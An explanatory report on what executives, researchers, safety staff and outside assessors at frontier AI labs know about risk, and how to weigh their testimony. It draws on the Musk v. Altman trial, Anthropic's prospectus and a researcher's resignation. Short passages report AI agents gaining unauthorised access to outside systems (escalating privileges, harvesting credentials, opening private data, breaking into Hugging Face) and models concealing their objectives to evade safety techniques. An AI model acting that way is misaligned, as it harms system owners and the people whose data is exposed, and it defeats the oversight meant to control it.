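# What different kinds of insiders know about frontier AI risks

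## Who counts as an insider, and what do insiders know that outsiders do not?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. An insider is anyone whose work for or inside such a company gives or gave them access to non-public information. Insiders include the chief executive, research staff, former employees, contractors employed by other firms, and testers from independent organisations to whom the company grants access. Governments and the public depend on these people for much of what they know about the risks of the newest models, because the models, the test results and the arguments over release all begin inside the company.

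### The parts of a lab

Researchers and engineers make a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the text in a vast collection. In post-training, they train the network further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work through hard problems. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

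Labs collect existing text to train their models, and data workers, usually employed by a supplier, write, label and rate examples. The labs' own models also produce training data for later models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the "privileged tasks" that shape a company's research and infrastructure.

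Safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards or help decide whether a model is safe to release. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the head of preparedness OpenAI advertised for in December 2025 would work out how a model could lead to serious harm, test whether it has the abilities required, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needs more safeguards. Other safety staff work mainly after release. OpenAI (2025) says its staff in these roles write the usage rules, monitor how people use the models and act against abuse.

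More senior people give approval. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These details may have changed, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Anthropic's process is broadly similar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the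 case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway.

At both companies, then, the people closest to the tests mostly advise, and someone further from the tests decides whether to release the model. A tester can therefore know exactly what a model did without knowing why management released it.

### What outsiders already get

Some of this is public. Labs normally publish a system card with each major model, reporting test results and safeguards. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Other reports, on incidents and on risks from models in internal use, go to government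 offices.

Labs sometimes volunteer more. On 1 September 2026, before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules. OpenAI said a suitably equipped Astra could discover new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them, without a human directing each step.

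The public record is thinnest on how AI companies use models internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis since updated, names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that staff appear to have used before the public could. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what a lab should disclose about such use. They want to know how long these models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Someone at each lab presumably knows the answers, or knows that the lab has not collected this information.

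### Four groups, and the people who have left

Insiders include executives and directors, model researchers, and safety staff. Executives and directors make or review the major decisions. Model researchers design and run the training, and are often the first to see what a new model can do. Safety staff know the results of tests for dangerous behaviour and how they advised management to respond.

The remaining insiders are contractors and outside assessors, who differ in how much they see. A data worker may see only the tasks that a supplier sends. An outside assessor, an independent organisation that a lab allows to test its models or investigate an incident on agreed terms, may see much more. OpenAI named four such organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026, for a pilot with on-site access and discussions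 with employees. Government testers in Britain and the United States also test some models before release, but the company developing the model has no obligation to heed them, as the newsletter Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Former staff belong with whichever group they left. They may be more or less free to talk than current staff, depending on what they signed and which laws cover them. Their inside knowledge dates from when they left, and how much that matters depends on the kind of claim they make.

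### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a tester at an invented lab is answering questions from a parliamentary committee. What she tells them can be of four kinds.

- An *observation* is a claim about something the speaker saw directly, such as a test result, a log or an email: "On 4 March the model switched off its own logging in six of forty attempts."
- An *account of practice* is a claim about how the company habitually works or decides: "Our results usually reach the release meeting the night before."
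- A *judgement of adequacy* is a claim that a safeguard, test or decision was or was not good enough: "Forty attempts were too few to clear that model."
- A *forecast* is a claim about what AI will do or cause in the future: "Within two years a model like this will cause a major power cut."

A log can settle whether an observation is correct. A claim about usual practice needs several witnesses or a series of records, because one instance is little evidence of a habit. Two honest testers can read the same log and disagree about what is adequate because they have different standards. A forecast can't be checked until events unfold, which is a problem when the committee wants to act sooner.

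Insider testimony mixes factual claims with judgments. Someone who tells a reporter that the company "rushed the tests" is making a claim about how many days testing took and a judgment that this was too few. Either may be right even if the other is wrong.

Leaving a company affects some kinds of insider knowledge more than others. Someone who read a log in 2024 still has first-hand knowledge of it, whatever the company has done since, but an account of the company's practices becomes outdated, sometimes quickly. Anthropic brought five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the company's update log (2026) describes the February version as a comprehensive rewrite. Anyone who left Anthropic that January has never worked under the current rules, though they can still be an excellent witness to the old ones.

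### What inside access is worth

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to quantify the insider's advantage in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). He estimates that the private information he would get from a job at a frontier lab would be as useful to him as learning everything he otherwise would about AI, rumours included, 2.5 months early. He counts only information that helps in making AI go well. He reports that the median view among the lab employees he has asked is similar.

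Shlegeris is an outsider, but he talks to lab researchers all the time and hears a good deal that never reaches the newspapers, so the figure would presumably be larger for an ordinary reader. He also guesses that a technical employee's knowledge would close more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive. If usefulness simply added up in months, the chief executive's lead would be under five months. Shlegeris does not do this calculation, and usefulness probably doesn't add up that way.

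He bases the figure on three areas of knowledge and thinks insiders have the largest advantage in safety work. Employees know far more than outsiders about how a lab trains a model to behave well, which problems keep coming up and how the staff deal with them. His central example is character training, the part of post-training that gives a model its personality and values. He argues that how a lab combines safety training with reinforcement learning for capabilities could matter a lot for judging whether a model might scheme against its makers. Employees also learn how colleagues react to bad news and which of them to trust, which isn't exactly secret but is hard for outsiders to assess. Some employees he knows changed their views on the risk moderately after seeing this material, while others didn't find it very revealing. One reader who replied to the essay thought labs were already fairly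 open about character training.

Insiders' knowledge of what models can do comes second, and it used to give them a bigger advantage. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept quiet about o1, its first "reasoning" model, for about ten. Competition has since pushed companies to release sooner. Even for Anthropic's Mythos, which the company initially held back, test results were published within a month of the model going into internal use. Being an insider also doesn't guarantee foresight; the public response to ChatGPT, for example, surprised the people who had built it.

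Shlegeris ranks algorithms last. He reasons that companies without the secrets are not far behind the companies that have them. This has some support from the research group Epoch AI, which found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. But makers of open models probably train them partly on the output of closed ones, and Shlegeris concedes that the gap in performance therefore understates the gap in methods. A commenter in the same discussion could not reconcile the small gap with a strong impression that labs had kept many trade secrets, and added that people inside labs work on an idea for years before their lab knows whether it will succeed.

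Insiders can also have information without grasping its importance. On the Latent Space podcast, in the episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, described a colleague who left for a competing lab after the reasoning work had succeeded but before OpenAI announced it. Brown said this person knew about the discovery but thought OpenAI was making too much of it. By his account, the rival lab changed the direction of its research only after o1 came out and the new colleagues reacted. This is one anecdote from an interested party, but it is a fair warning against assuming that insiders understand the significance of what they know.

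Policymakers should not rely heavily on the 2.5-month estimate. It is Shlegeris's guess, checked informally with some staff, and he says he is not very sure of it and would like someone to run a proper survey. The larger problem is that it measures what matters for his purpose, deciding which safety research to do, and late news is often nearly as good as early news for that. A regulator may need to know whether a lab followed its own framework in March, or who overruled the testers. Such facts may never become public, and a crystal ball that shows only what outsiders eventually hear would not reveal them, however far ahead it looked.

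Insiders' advantage may also grow, though Shlegeris expects it to shrink in the near term as competition forces quick releases. If one company's models begin to speed up its own research and it pulls clearly ahead, it would be under less pressure to release its best model. Less gossip might reach outsiders then, too. Even if releases stayed prompt, outsiders would learn less from products that hide more of the model's workings, such as finished applications instead of direct access to the model. And if AI progress speeds up, a two-month lag would leave outsiders further behind.

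Some people in the field share the worry about secrecy. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and 20% expected public release. These are forecasts from a small sample, and commercial pressure to sell, leaks, a culture of boasting, and laws such as SB 53 all work against secrecy. OpenAI's early announcement about Astra is some evidence for the more optimistic view that labs will be open.

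### Why one insider sees only part of the picture

Labs restrict which of their own staff can see certain information, which is called compartmentalisation. They do this mainly for security, since people cannot leak secrets they never had or have them stolen. OpenAI's version is called "information tenting". While the company was developing o1 under the codename Strawberry, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." According to SiliconANGLE's July 2025 report, the same person said the company later began briefing people on the particular things they needed.

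In October 2024, Anthropic set out plans for several clearance levels and for role-based permissions that would cover even training techniques. Under its current policy, at least 200 employees receive the Risk Reports unredacted, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

Division of labour can also limit what insiders know, even without secrecy. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), nobody disputes that different senior people are now responsible for biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. A specialist in one of those subjects may know little about the other. An employee may not have heard of a problem simply because another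 team was responsible for it.

Most insiders know even less about rival labs. An employee sees one company's private information and has to wait for news of the others, though employees often hear better gossip than the public does. Shlegeris reports hearing juicy rumours about one lab from friends at another, and a commenter on his essay thought that secrets spread between labs much more easily than to developers of open models. But rumours are a poor basis for decisions, and the companies seem to recognise this. Some commitments in Anthropic's policy depend on how far ahead its competitors are and how well they protect their models. The company concedes in the policy that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether those conditions hold.

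## What do executives and board members know?

Senior executives are the main exception to the rule that an insider sees only one part of a lab. They set release dates, divide up the computing budget, negotiate with governments and make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Staff also bring them the incidents that nobody lower down can settle. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, is also Google's chief AI architect. The second job helps him resolve disputes over Google's scarce AI chips, according to *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), the Arabic version of a Financial Times interview. He can compare the requests from all the teams, while a researcher on one team knows only what that team asked for and got.

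Even fewer people probably know the details of government contracts. Anthropic refused to agree that the US government could use its models for any lawful purpose, terms that would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the two sides are still in court, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). An engineer might know which model the Pentagon was running, but only a few executives and their lawyers would know what each side offered before the talks broke down.

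Executives get most of their information about the models in summary, though. They rarely see raw logs, and the summaries leave out some of the doubts of the people who read the logs. Suppose the invented tester from the parliamentary committee writes in her report that forty attempts were too few to clear the model. Her manager, condensing a dozen reports, writes "no blocking issues", and the people at the release meeting see a green cell in a table. Nobody has lied, and the chief executive can later truthfully swear that no objection reached the meeting. Outsiders can't easily establish how often this happens, because the papers executives receive don't record the doubts that managers dropped.

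Executives may now be unable to pass on some evidence because no employee has read it. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. The company also said that this autonomous work could outpace the people who are supposed to review it, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

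Directors are further removed from the company's work than executives are. A board can dismiss the chief executive, but its independent members, who don't work for the company, learn about the business largely from the executives they are supposed to supervise. A director's statement that "management told us the tests were complete" is therefore good evidence of what management said, but not of whether the tests were complete. Directors can also reliably report what they were not told.

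### What OpenAI's board was not told

The best-known testimony of this kind comes from Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him departed. In May 2024 Toner gave her reasons on a podcast. According to PYMNTS, she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with the company's startup fund, and that he had several times given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

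She repeated part of this under oath in 2026. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial live, reported her saying that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She also testified that no single act led to the dismissal. Newsday quoted her as saying the directors saw a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

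Toner was better placed to know some of these claims than others. She knew firsthand whether anyone had told her about ChatGPT in advance. She also knew firsthand what Altman told the board about safety processes, but to know that his description was inaccurate, she needed a second source for what the processes really were, presumably a document or an employee. How far to believe her on that claim depends on how good that source was.

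Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Those statements address his intent, not whether anyone told the directors about ChatGPT before its launch. In fairness to Altman, ChatGPT's success surprised even its makers, so the launch may not have seemed important enough to bring to the board. Directors who hear only about what management considers important will miss whatever management underestimates.

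### Where the case against Altman came from

Toner gave that evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor. Musk accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the organisation's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026, and many current and former OpenAI leaders testified. The case put people under oath who had until then spoken through leaks, podcasts and posts, though a verdict on the nonprofit mission would not establish whether Altman had misled his directors.

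The central document was a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, wrote for the board in 2023. It accused Sam Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, RTÉ reported. From a distance, this looks like the finding of an independent investigator who saw events up close.

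The sworn evidence shows that Sutskever's memo relied on material from another executive. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, before the trial, and went through parts of the memo with him page by page. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said of the memo's screenshots that "most or all, I don't remember" came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. He said he had included them to build a picture out of many small pieces of evidence. He thought the director Adam D'Angelo had most likely asked for the memo, and remembered D'Angelo asking whether he had screenshots.

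Murati seems to have contributed more than screenshots. The Verge (2026) reported that, by some accounts, she more or less started the internal conversation about Altman and also passed Sutskever records of text messages and allegations about Altman's time running Y Combinator, a startup investor. Because she worked at OpenAI, she is unlikely to have witnessed what happened at Y Combinator, so the board was probably reading hearsay two or three steps removed from the events.

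Corroborating an insider's claim requires a supporting document or a person who did not learn it from that insider. Murati, Sutskever and Toner all testified to a problem with Altman's honesty, but their accounts are not fully independent. Much of what Sutskever wrote came from Murati, and Toner said the board's decision began when Sutskever approached her. Murati may be the source of much of what all three said about how Altman treated his executives.

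Murati was not the only source of concerns about Altman. Sutskever had worked with him for years and had concerns too, and Toner saw how little the board was told. A genuine screenshot is still documentary evidence after it has been passed along, although the person who selects the screenshots also decides what to leave out. In 2026 the court heard recorded testimony from Murati herself. She said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony is stronger evidence than the same material in someone else's memo, because lawyers could question her.

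The witnesses' later conduct complicates their testimony a little. Murati publicly supported Altman's return in 2023, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. They may have doubted their own case, but they could equally have been reacting to the threat by nearly the whole staff to resign. The testimony was also clearly useful to Musk's side. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes his lawyers citing Murati, Sutskever and Toner in cross-examination to attack Altman's credibility.

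The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, and they suspected he was not being honest with them. To find out, they turned to one of his executives, who turned to another. They apparently had no reliable way to get the evidence except through the management they were investigating.

### What Altman knew about the exit agreements

Accounts of what an executive knew sometimes come from the executive. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. For many employees, that equity was most of their wealth. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, replied on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it but should have.

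A few days later, Vox published some of the documents, including incorporation papers for the company that handled OpenAI's staff equity. The papers gave that company broad powers to take equity back from former employees and carried Altman's signature, dated April 2023. OpenAI said it was removing the more onerous language, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that June.

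Altman's signature is strong evidence that he was given the documents, but weaker evidence that he read them. Chief executives sign long documents on their lawyers' advice, and he may have approved the power without noticing it, or without knowing that staff were using it to pressure people who were leaving. The documents don't prove that he lied, but they do rule out the reading of his statement most favorable to him, that other people created the clause without involving him.

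The two remaining possibilities have similar implications for a regulator. If Altman knew, the statement was false. If he signed without reading, he was wrong about a practice that affected every departing employee, so even his sincere assurances about other company practices need checking against the paperwork. His claim that nobody had ever lost vested equity is much easier to test, since the company's equity records would settle it.

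### Did AI speed up Google DeepMind?

Executives' views can also differ from their company's published findings even when nobody has hidden anything. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI was writing most of its production code. The lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

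In the interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term means that AI systems help people design, train and debug successor systems.

The two statements mostly don't conflict, because they measure different things. The October finding was about whether the index was rising faster than before, while Kavukcuoglu was describing how much AI contributed to the rise. As an invented example, suppose a lab's index rises ten points every year, but each ten points takes more work than the last. If AI supplies the extra work, and the index would have risen only six points without it, then AI is responsible for four of the ten points. That is a major factor, yet a chart of the index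 would show no speed-up. The chart would look the same if AI had contributed nothing and the work had not become harder. Nobody can observe the same year without AI, so the chart alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Kavukcuoglu was also talking partly about the pace of releases. Google had put out four Gemini 4 models in recent months, but a lab can release models more often without its best model improving faster. The 88% figure does not contradict him either, because AI that helps a scientist debug a training run counts as self-improvement under the definition above, even if a human directs the work throughout.

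The explanations still differ on causes. DeepMind attributed Argon's unusual score to computing power and organisation, while Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the recent jump. But he gave other explanations in the same interview. Morris quotes him as saying that no sudden change had made the lab good overnight, and that bets it had placed six or seven months earlier were gradually producing results. Kavukcuoglu also pointed to Google's ownership of everything from the chips to the finished products.

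He had commercial reasons to sound bullish. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had declared Gemini finished. In October, Google's parent company Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day, after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year. Saying that AI helps build better AI could reassure those investors. DeepMind may also have had a motive in its October report, since finding no acceleration gives regulators less cause for alarm. But the report included measurements, so it is better evidence of whether progress has sped up than a remark in an interview. Neither establishes much about the causes. DeepMind could provide better evidence by publishing the index for the months since, or by giving similar research tasks to teams with and without the models.

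### How liability changes what executives say

Lying under oath is a crime, so executives choose their words more carefully in testimony than in interviews, where a mistake risks embarrassment. Sutskever's "most or all, I don't remember" is typical of careful witnesses, and Altman testified that he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations against him. Prosecutors can rarely prove that someone remembers more than they admit. But testimony is good at bringing out facts that a speaker would never volunteer. It is hard to imagine Sutskever explaining in an interview, unprompted, whose screenshots he had used.

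When a company sells shares, the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the document filed before the sale and the banks that underwrote it if that document contains a material falsehood or omission. The State of AI, a trade site, argued in September 2026 that existential risk had until then been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that this would change once officers had to sign a filing that covered it.

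The risk section of Anthropic's filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the section filled 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it run with a high degree of autonomy. The company added that a catastrophic incident might be more than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover.

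Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is blunter in conversation. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September 2026 he said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the labs, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, that Anthropic played down the danger. He found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems of controlling the models as ordinary business troubles.

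This is partly because securities law requires a prospectus to cover what could hurt shareholders, so even a disaster appears as something that could "adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little in the filing about the risks to everyone else. That is a fair complaint about the law, and a reason not to treat a prospectus as a company's full view of what its technology might do to the world.

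Investors sue companies for leaving out a risk, but hardly ever for listing one that never came true, so lawyers add every danger they can think of. The appearance of a risk in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the company thinks it likely. Statements about what has already happened are stronger evidence, and more useful to policymakers, because a false one is easy to sue over. For example, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One had found a password, used it to get administrator rights, and gone on to gather more credentials, alter settings and open a person's private data. The company reported no sign that any of the four had aims beyond the task it had set them. It also said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their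 objectives.

Share sales can also make executives go quiet. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* describes how US law bars a company from offering shares between deciding to go public and filing openly, and how lawyers count publicity that builds investor interest as an offer. Amodei's September warning fell in that period, so the rule doesn't stop all talk of danger. But an executive who says little in those months may be following legal advice, so policymakers shouldn't be reassured by the silence.

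### Are the warnings confessions or advertising?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind" in September 2026, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to have the aims its makers intend, and monitoring means detecting when it doesn't.

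Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the person making them, on the theory that people don't usually lie to their own disadvantage. Pachocki's essay has some claim to that weight, because OpenAI makes money by selling these models and its chief scientist was saying that nobody, including OpenAI, can control them well enough to keep going at this pace. Regulators could quote the essay when proposing limits, as could plaintiffs in court. OpenAI also took action at the time, pausing parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer.

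The less flattering reading is that executives warn about danger because it helps sell their products. After Anthropic filed confidentially to go public and then published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had accused the company of "doom marketing" for years. Customers may conclude that a product powerful enough to frighten its makers is worth buying. Calls for rules can also suit the leading companies, which can best afford to comply. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, answered the September warnings by pointing to a long history of technology companies saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, his example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside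 audits in Massachusetts and other states.

Anthropic's share sale is some evidence against the view that such warnings hurt the company that makes them. The company raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 with a prospectus that spelled out the risk to humanity, and its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Investors may have ignored the warnings as boilerplate, or believed them and bought anyway. Either way, the warnings didn't prevent a successful sale, and an admission deserves little extra credibility if it does the speaker little harm.

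An executive can be honestly frightened of AI and also work for a company that profits from the fear. Asking for rules that bind every lab doesn't show whether an executive is sincere, since both a sincere executive in a race and a cynical one would want such rules. Opposition to audits is more informative, because a company that believes its monitoring is inadequate has an obvious reason to want outsiders to check it. Still, OpenAI may have had reasonable objections to particular bills.

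Pachocki's statement is a judgement of adequacy with no test result or log to support it, which limits what it can establish. He is about as well placed as anyone to make that judgement about OpenAI, but when he extends it to every lab, he is relying on what rivals publish and what their staff let slip. His phrase "for much longer" is also compatible with OpenAI's release of a model that Thursday. A committee that called him as a witness could ask which failures OpenAI's monitors had missed, and what result would persuade him that it was time to slow down.

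## What do the researchers who build the models know?

The researchers who train the models see less of the company than executives do, but in more detail. They can watch a new model's scores rise during training, so they often know what it can do before the chief executive gets a written summary. They know which training methods the team tried and which it dropped, how closely anyone reads the code before it runs, and how much of an experiment an AI now sets up by itself.

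What researchers see depends heavily on which stage of training they work on. Pretraining comes first, and many of the tests that matter for a release come near the end, when the pretraining team may already be working on the next model. OpenAI began training a more powerful model than Astra on 28 August 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. It released Astra about a week later. Someone working on the new model could have told a regulator a good deal about it, but perhaps nothing about why management thought Astra was safe to release.

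Researchers see even less of their lab's contracts. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop Google from signing a deal with the Pentagon that did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he recounts sending 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight mechanisms to Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive. Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, who never got back to Turner. Google signed a few weeks later. It did not announce the deal internally, so Turner found out from a Signal group. Few employees can have followed the contract more closely, but even afterwards he wrote only that it "reportedly" had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's, which suggests that he had not read it.

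### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on X that he had quit. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He said neither company was acting responsibly and both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

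He blamed OpenAI's staff, who in his view "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He also blamed Anthropic's staff, who he said understand the stakes but are racing anyway because they believe no rival would be as responsible if it won the race.

The post drew more than 150 million views in about two days. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Within days, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

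Coxon gave up money to say this. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also accused OpenAI, in which he still holds shares, and a slowdown across the industry would presumably cost him money. That makes it less likely that he spoke out to damage a competitor of OpenAI.

In the same interview he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried that a company under pressure to race might later cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He probably says Anthropic is not acting responsibly because he thinks racing towards superintelligence is irresponsible even if everyone follows the safety procedures. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgement about a strategy that Anthropic pursues in public, so his four months inside the company add little to it.

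Some journalists complained that Coxon had offered no proof. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and that Ian Krietzberg of Puck News objected that he revealed nothing new to the public about either company's practices. Both had a point, since Coxon named no project that a regulator could stop and no decision that a manager got wrong. Forlini makes the same complaint but suggests that other researchers may find it easier to speak if the first one didn't present evidence.

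Two current Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct about what staff believe, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

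These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about beliefs, since Hubinger and Marks were reporting their own, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true. Colleagues read the same internal documents and hear the same arguments, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers. The worry is also narrower than many readers of the post may have assumed. Queally (2026) quotes a clarification from inside Anthropic that the risk from present models is low, and that the real concern is superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

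### The New York City Council hearing

Four weeks later Coxon had a chance to be more specific. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council met to examine the risks of AI and consider ten bills on it. All 51 members sat as a Committee of the Whole, for the first time since 2022. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and 106 people spoke, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026), a public archive with the full text. Chen (2026) reported that morning in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had also invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially".

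Three former researchers gave evidence to the council. Coxon came voluntarily and in person. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, testified remotely under subpoena. The council rarely issues subpoenas, and it probably didn't need one for Turner, since he had already published an essay in July about why he left.

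Some of the witnesses had much more recent knowledge than others. Coxon had left Anthropic less than a month earlier, but he had worked there for only four months, and his knowledge of OpenAI presumably ended in the spring. Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June, so his knowledge was almost four months old. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, before the company announced its first reasoning model. ABC News described the witnesses as recently departed employees, but only two of them were.

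The companies mostly sent policy staff to the New York City hearing. Morgan Dwyer spoke for OpenAI, Shane Cahill for Meta and Alice Friend for Google. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Meta had agreed early, and that the other three agreed only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, did not attend despite a subpoena. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that it testified at a follow-up hearing later that month, after Menin threatened further legal action.

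Menin asked each of the four companies' representatives to quantify the worst-case risk, and none could. Cahill did not have a precise framework to hand, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Dwyer answered "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called that answer "flippant at best".

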